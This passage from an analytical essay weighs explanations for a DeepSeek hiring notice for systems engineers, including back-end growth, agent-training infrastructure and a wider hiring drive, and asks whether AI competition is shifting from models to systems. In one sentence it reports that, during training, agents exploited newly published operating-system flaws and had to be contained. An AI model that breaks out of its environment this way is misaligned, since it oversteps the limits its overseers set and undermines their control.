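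Little is known about rivals' staffing, and what is known does not show a common pattern. Moonshot, for instance, did not expand after the success of Kimi K3, so a successful model does not always lead to a large recruitment drive. This doesn't refute Wang, because Moonshot could have replaced researchers with engineers without growing.

### Other explanations for the notice

Three other explanations fit the notice without assuming that models have converged.

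**DeepSeek has outgrown its back end.** Cui and 龙 both explain the hiring this way, and the outages and rapid rise in API traffic support them. Chen partly agrees, since he says that surging numbers of users and agent tasks have made systems more complex. But a popular AI service needs more back-end engineers however good its model is, so hiring them for this reason would not show that competition is shifting away from models.

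**Training agents takes systems engineers.** DeepSeek told applicants that DSec was helping to develop its next generation of models. V4.1-Flash's gains in agent training came from more and better tasks and environments, and supplying those is largely systems work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes other systems work in training too. The last stage combined what more than 40 specialised models had learned, and DeepSeek had to keep all of them available to the training system. Engineers also had to contain agents that exploited newly published flaws in the operating system. Hiring for these posts is therefore a way to compete on models.

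**The September notice is one batch from a larger hiring drive.** DeepSeek also recruited for work on the models themselves in June and November. Someone who read only the September notice might think DeepSeek had stopped caring about research, while the June notice alone might have given the impression that it was about to expand everything.

The first two explanations have the most direct support, because DeepSeek's descriptions of the jobs mention both growth and model training. The third explains why researchers are missing from the list but not why DeepSeek needed so many engineers at once. All three could be true.

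They also reduce the value of the notice as evidence for Chen's view. Suppose a reader begins by thinking that a shift to systems is as likely as not. If a shift would make such a notice 90 per cent likely, and the other explanations would make it 80 per cent likely without a shift, the reader should now believe in the shift with a probability of:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent

The figures are illustrative, but the hiring notice would be strong evidence of a shift only if DeepSeek were unlikely to have published it for any other reason.

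### How could defenders of the shift reply?

Defenders could concede that US models are better at the most difficult work but argue that most paying customers don't need that work done. DeepSeek estimates that V4.1-Flash can complete more than 95 per cent of real-world tasks. That is the company's estimate for its own product, but usage also suggests that the model is good enough for many customers. Zhang reported that in early November V4.1-Flash processed more tokens on OpenRouter than any other model, less than two weeks after it had scored 26 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, and many evidently preferred a cheap one that met their needs.

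This is the best evidence for Chen's second step, but it counts tokens rather than revenue, so a competitor with higher prices could process fewer tokens and earn more. OpenRouter also attracts people who compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Defenders could add that a reliable service built into customers' businesses may be a longer-lasting advantage than a good model, which rivals might match within months. This argument has some merit, but DeepSeek has published the design of DSec and the source code of its harness and file system, so competitors can copy parts of its systems too. The new engineers would provide experience of running those systems, which is harder to copy.

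A commentary on the Chinese financial site 金融界 argues more modestly that companies are still competing over models but have also begun competing over engineering. This fits the evidence better than Chen's claim because it allows training and systems to become more important at the same time.

Later events could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competition has shifted to systems | Customers stay with cheap, reliable services when a much better model appears, and several developers spend a smaller share of their money on training |
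| DeepSeek outgrew its back end | Many of the engineers join the API and online services, outages become shorter, and hiring slows once the new systems work |
| Agent training needs engineers | Many join DSec and the research platform, and DeepSeek keeps increasing the number of sandboxes and the computing it uses for training |
| September was one batch of a larger drive | DeepSeek also hires many researchers, so engineers make up a smaller share of the year's recruits than of September's posts |

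The release of a much better model would be especially informative, because DeepSeek's team of API engineers cannot change within weeks. If most of DeepSeek's customers moved to a better but more expensive rival in that time, Chen's second step would be doubtful. If they stayed, that would support it, unless DeepSeek had cut its prices at the same time. A count of staff by function would help assess the other three explanations, and DeepSeek's prospectus may include one.
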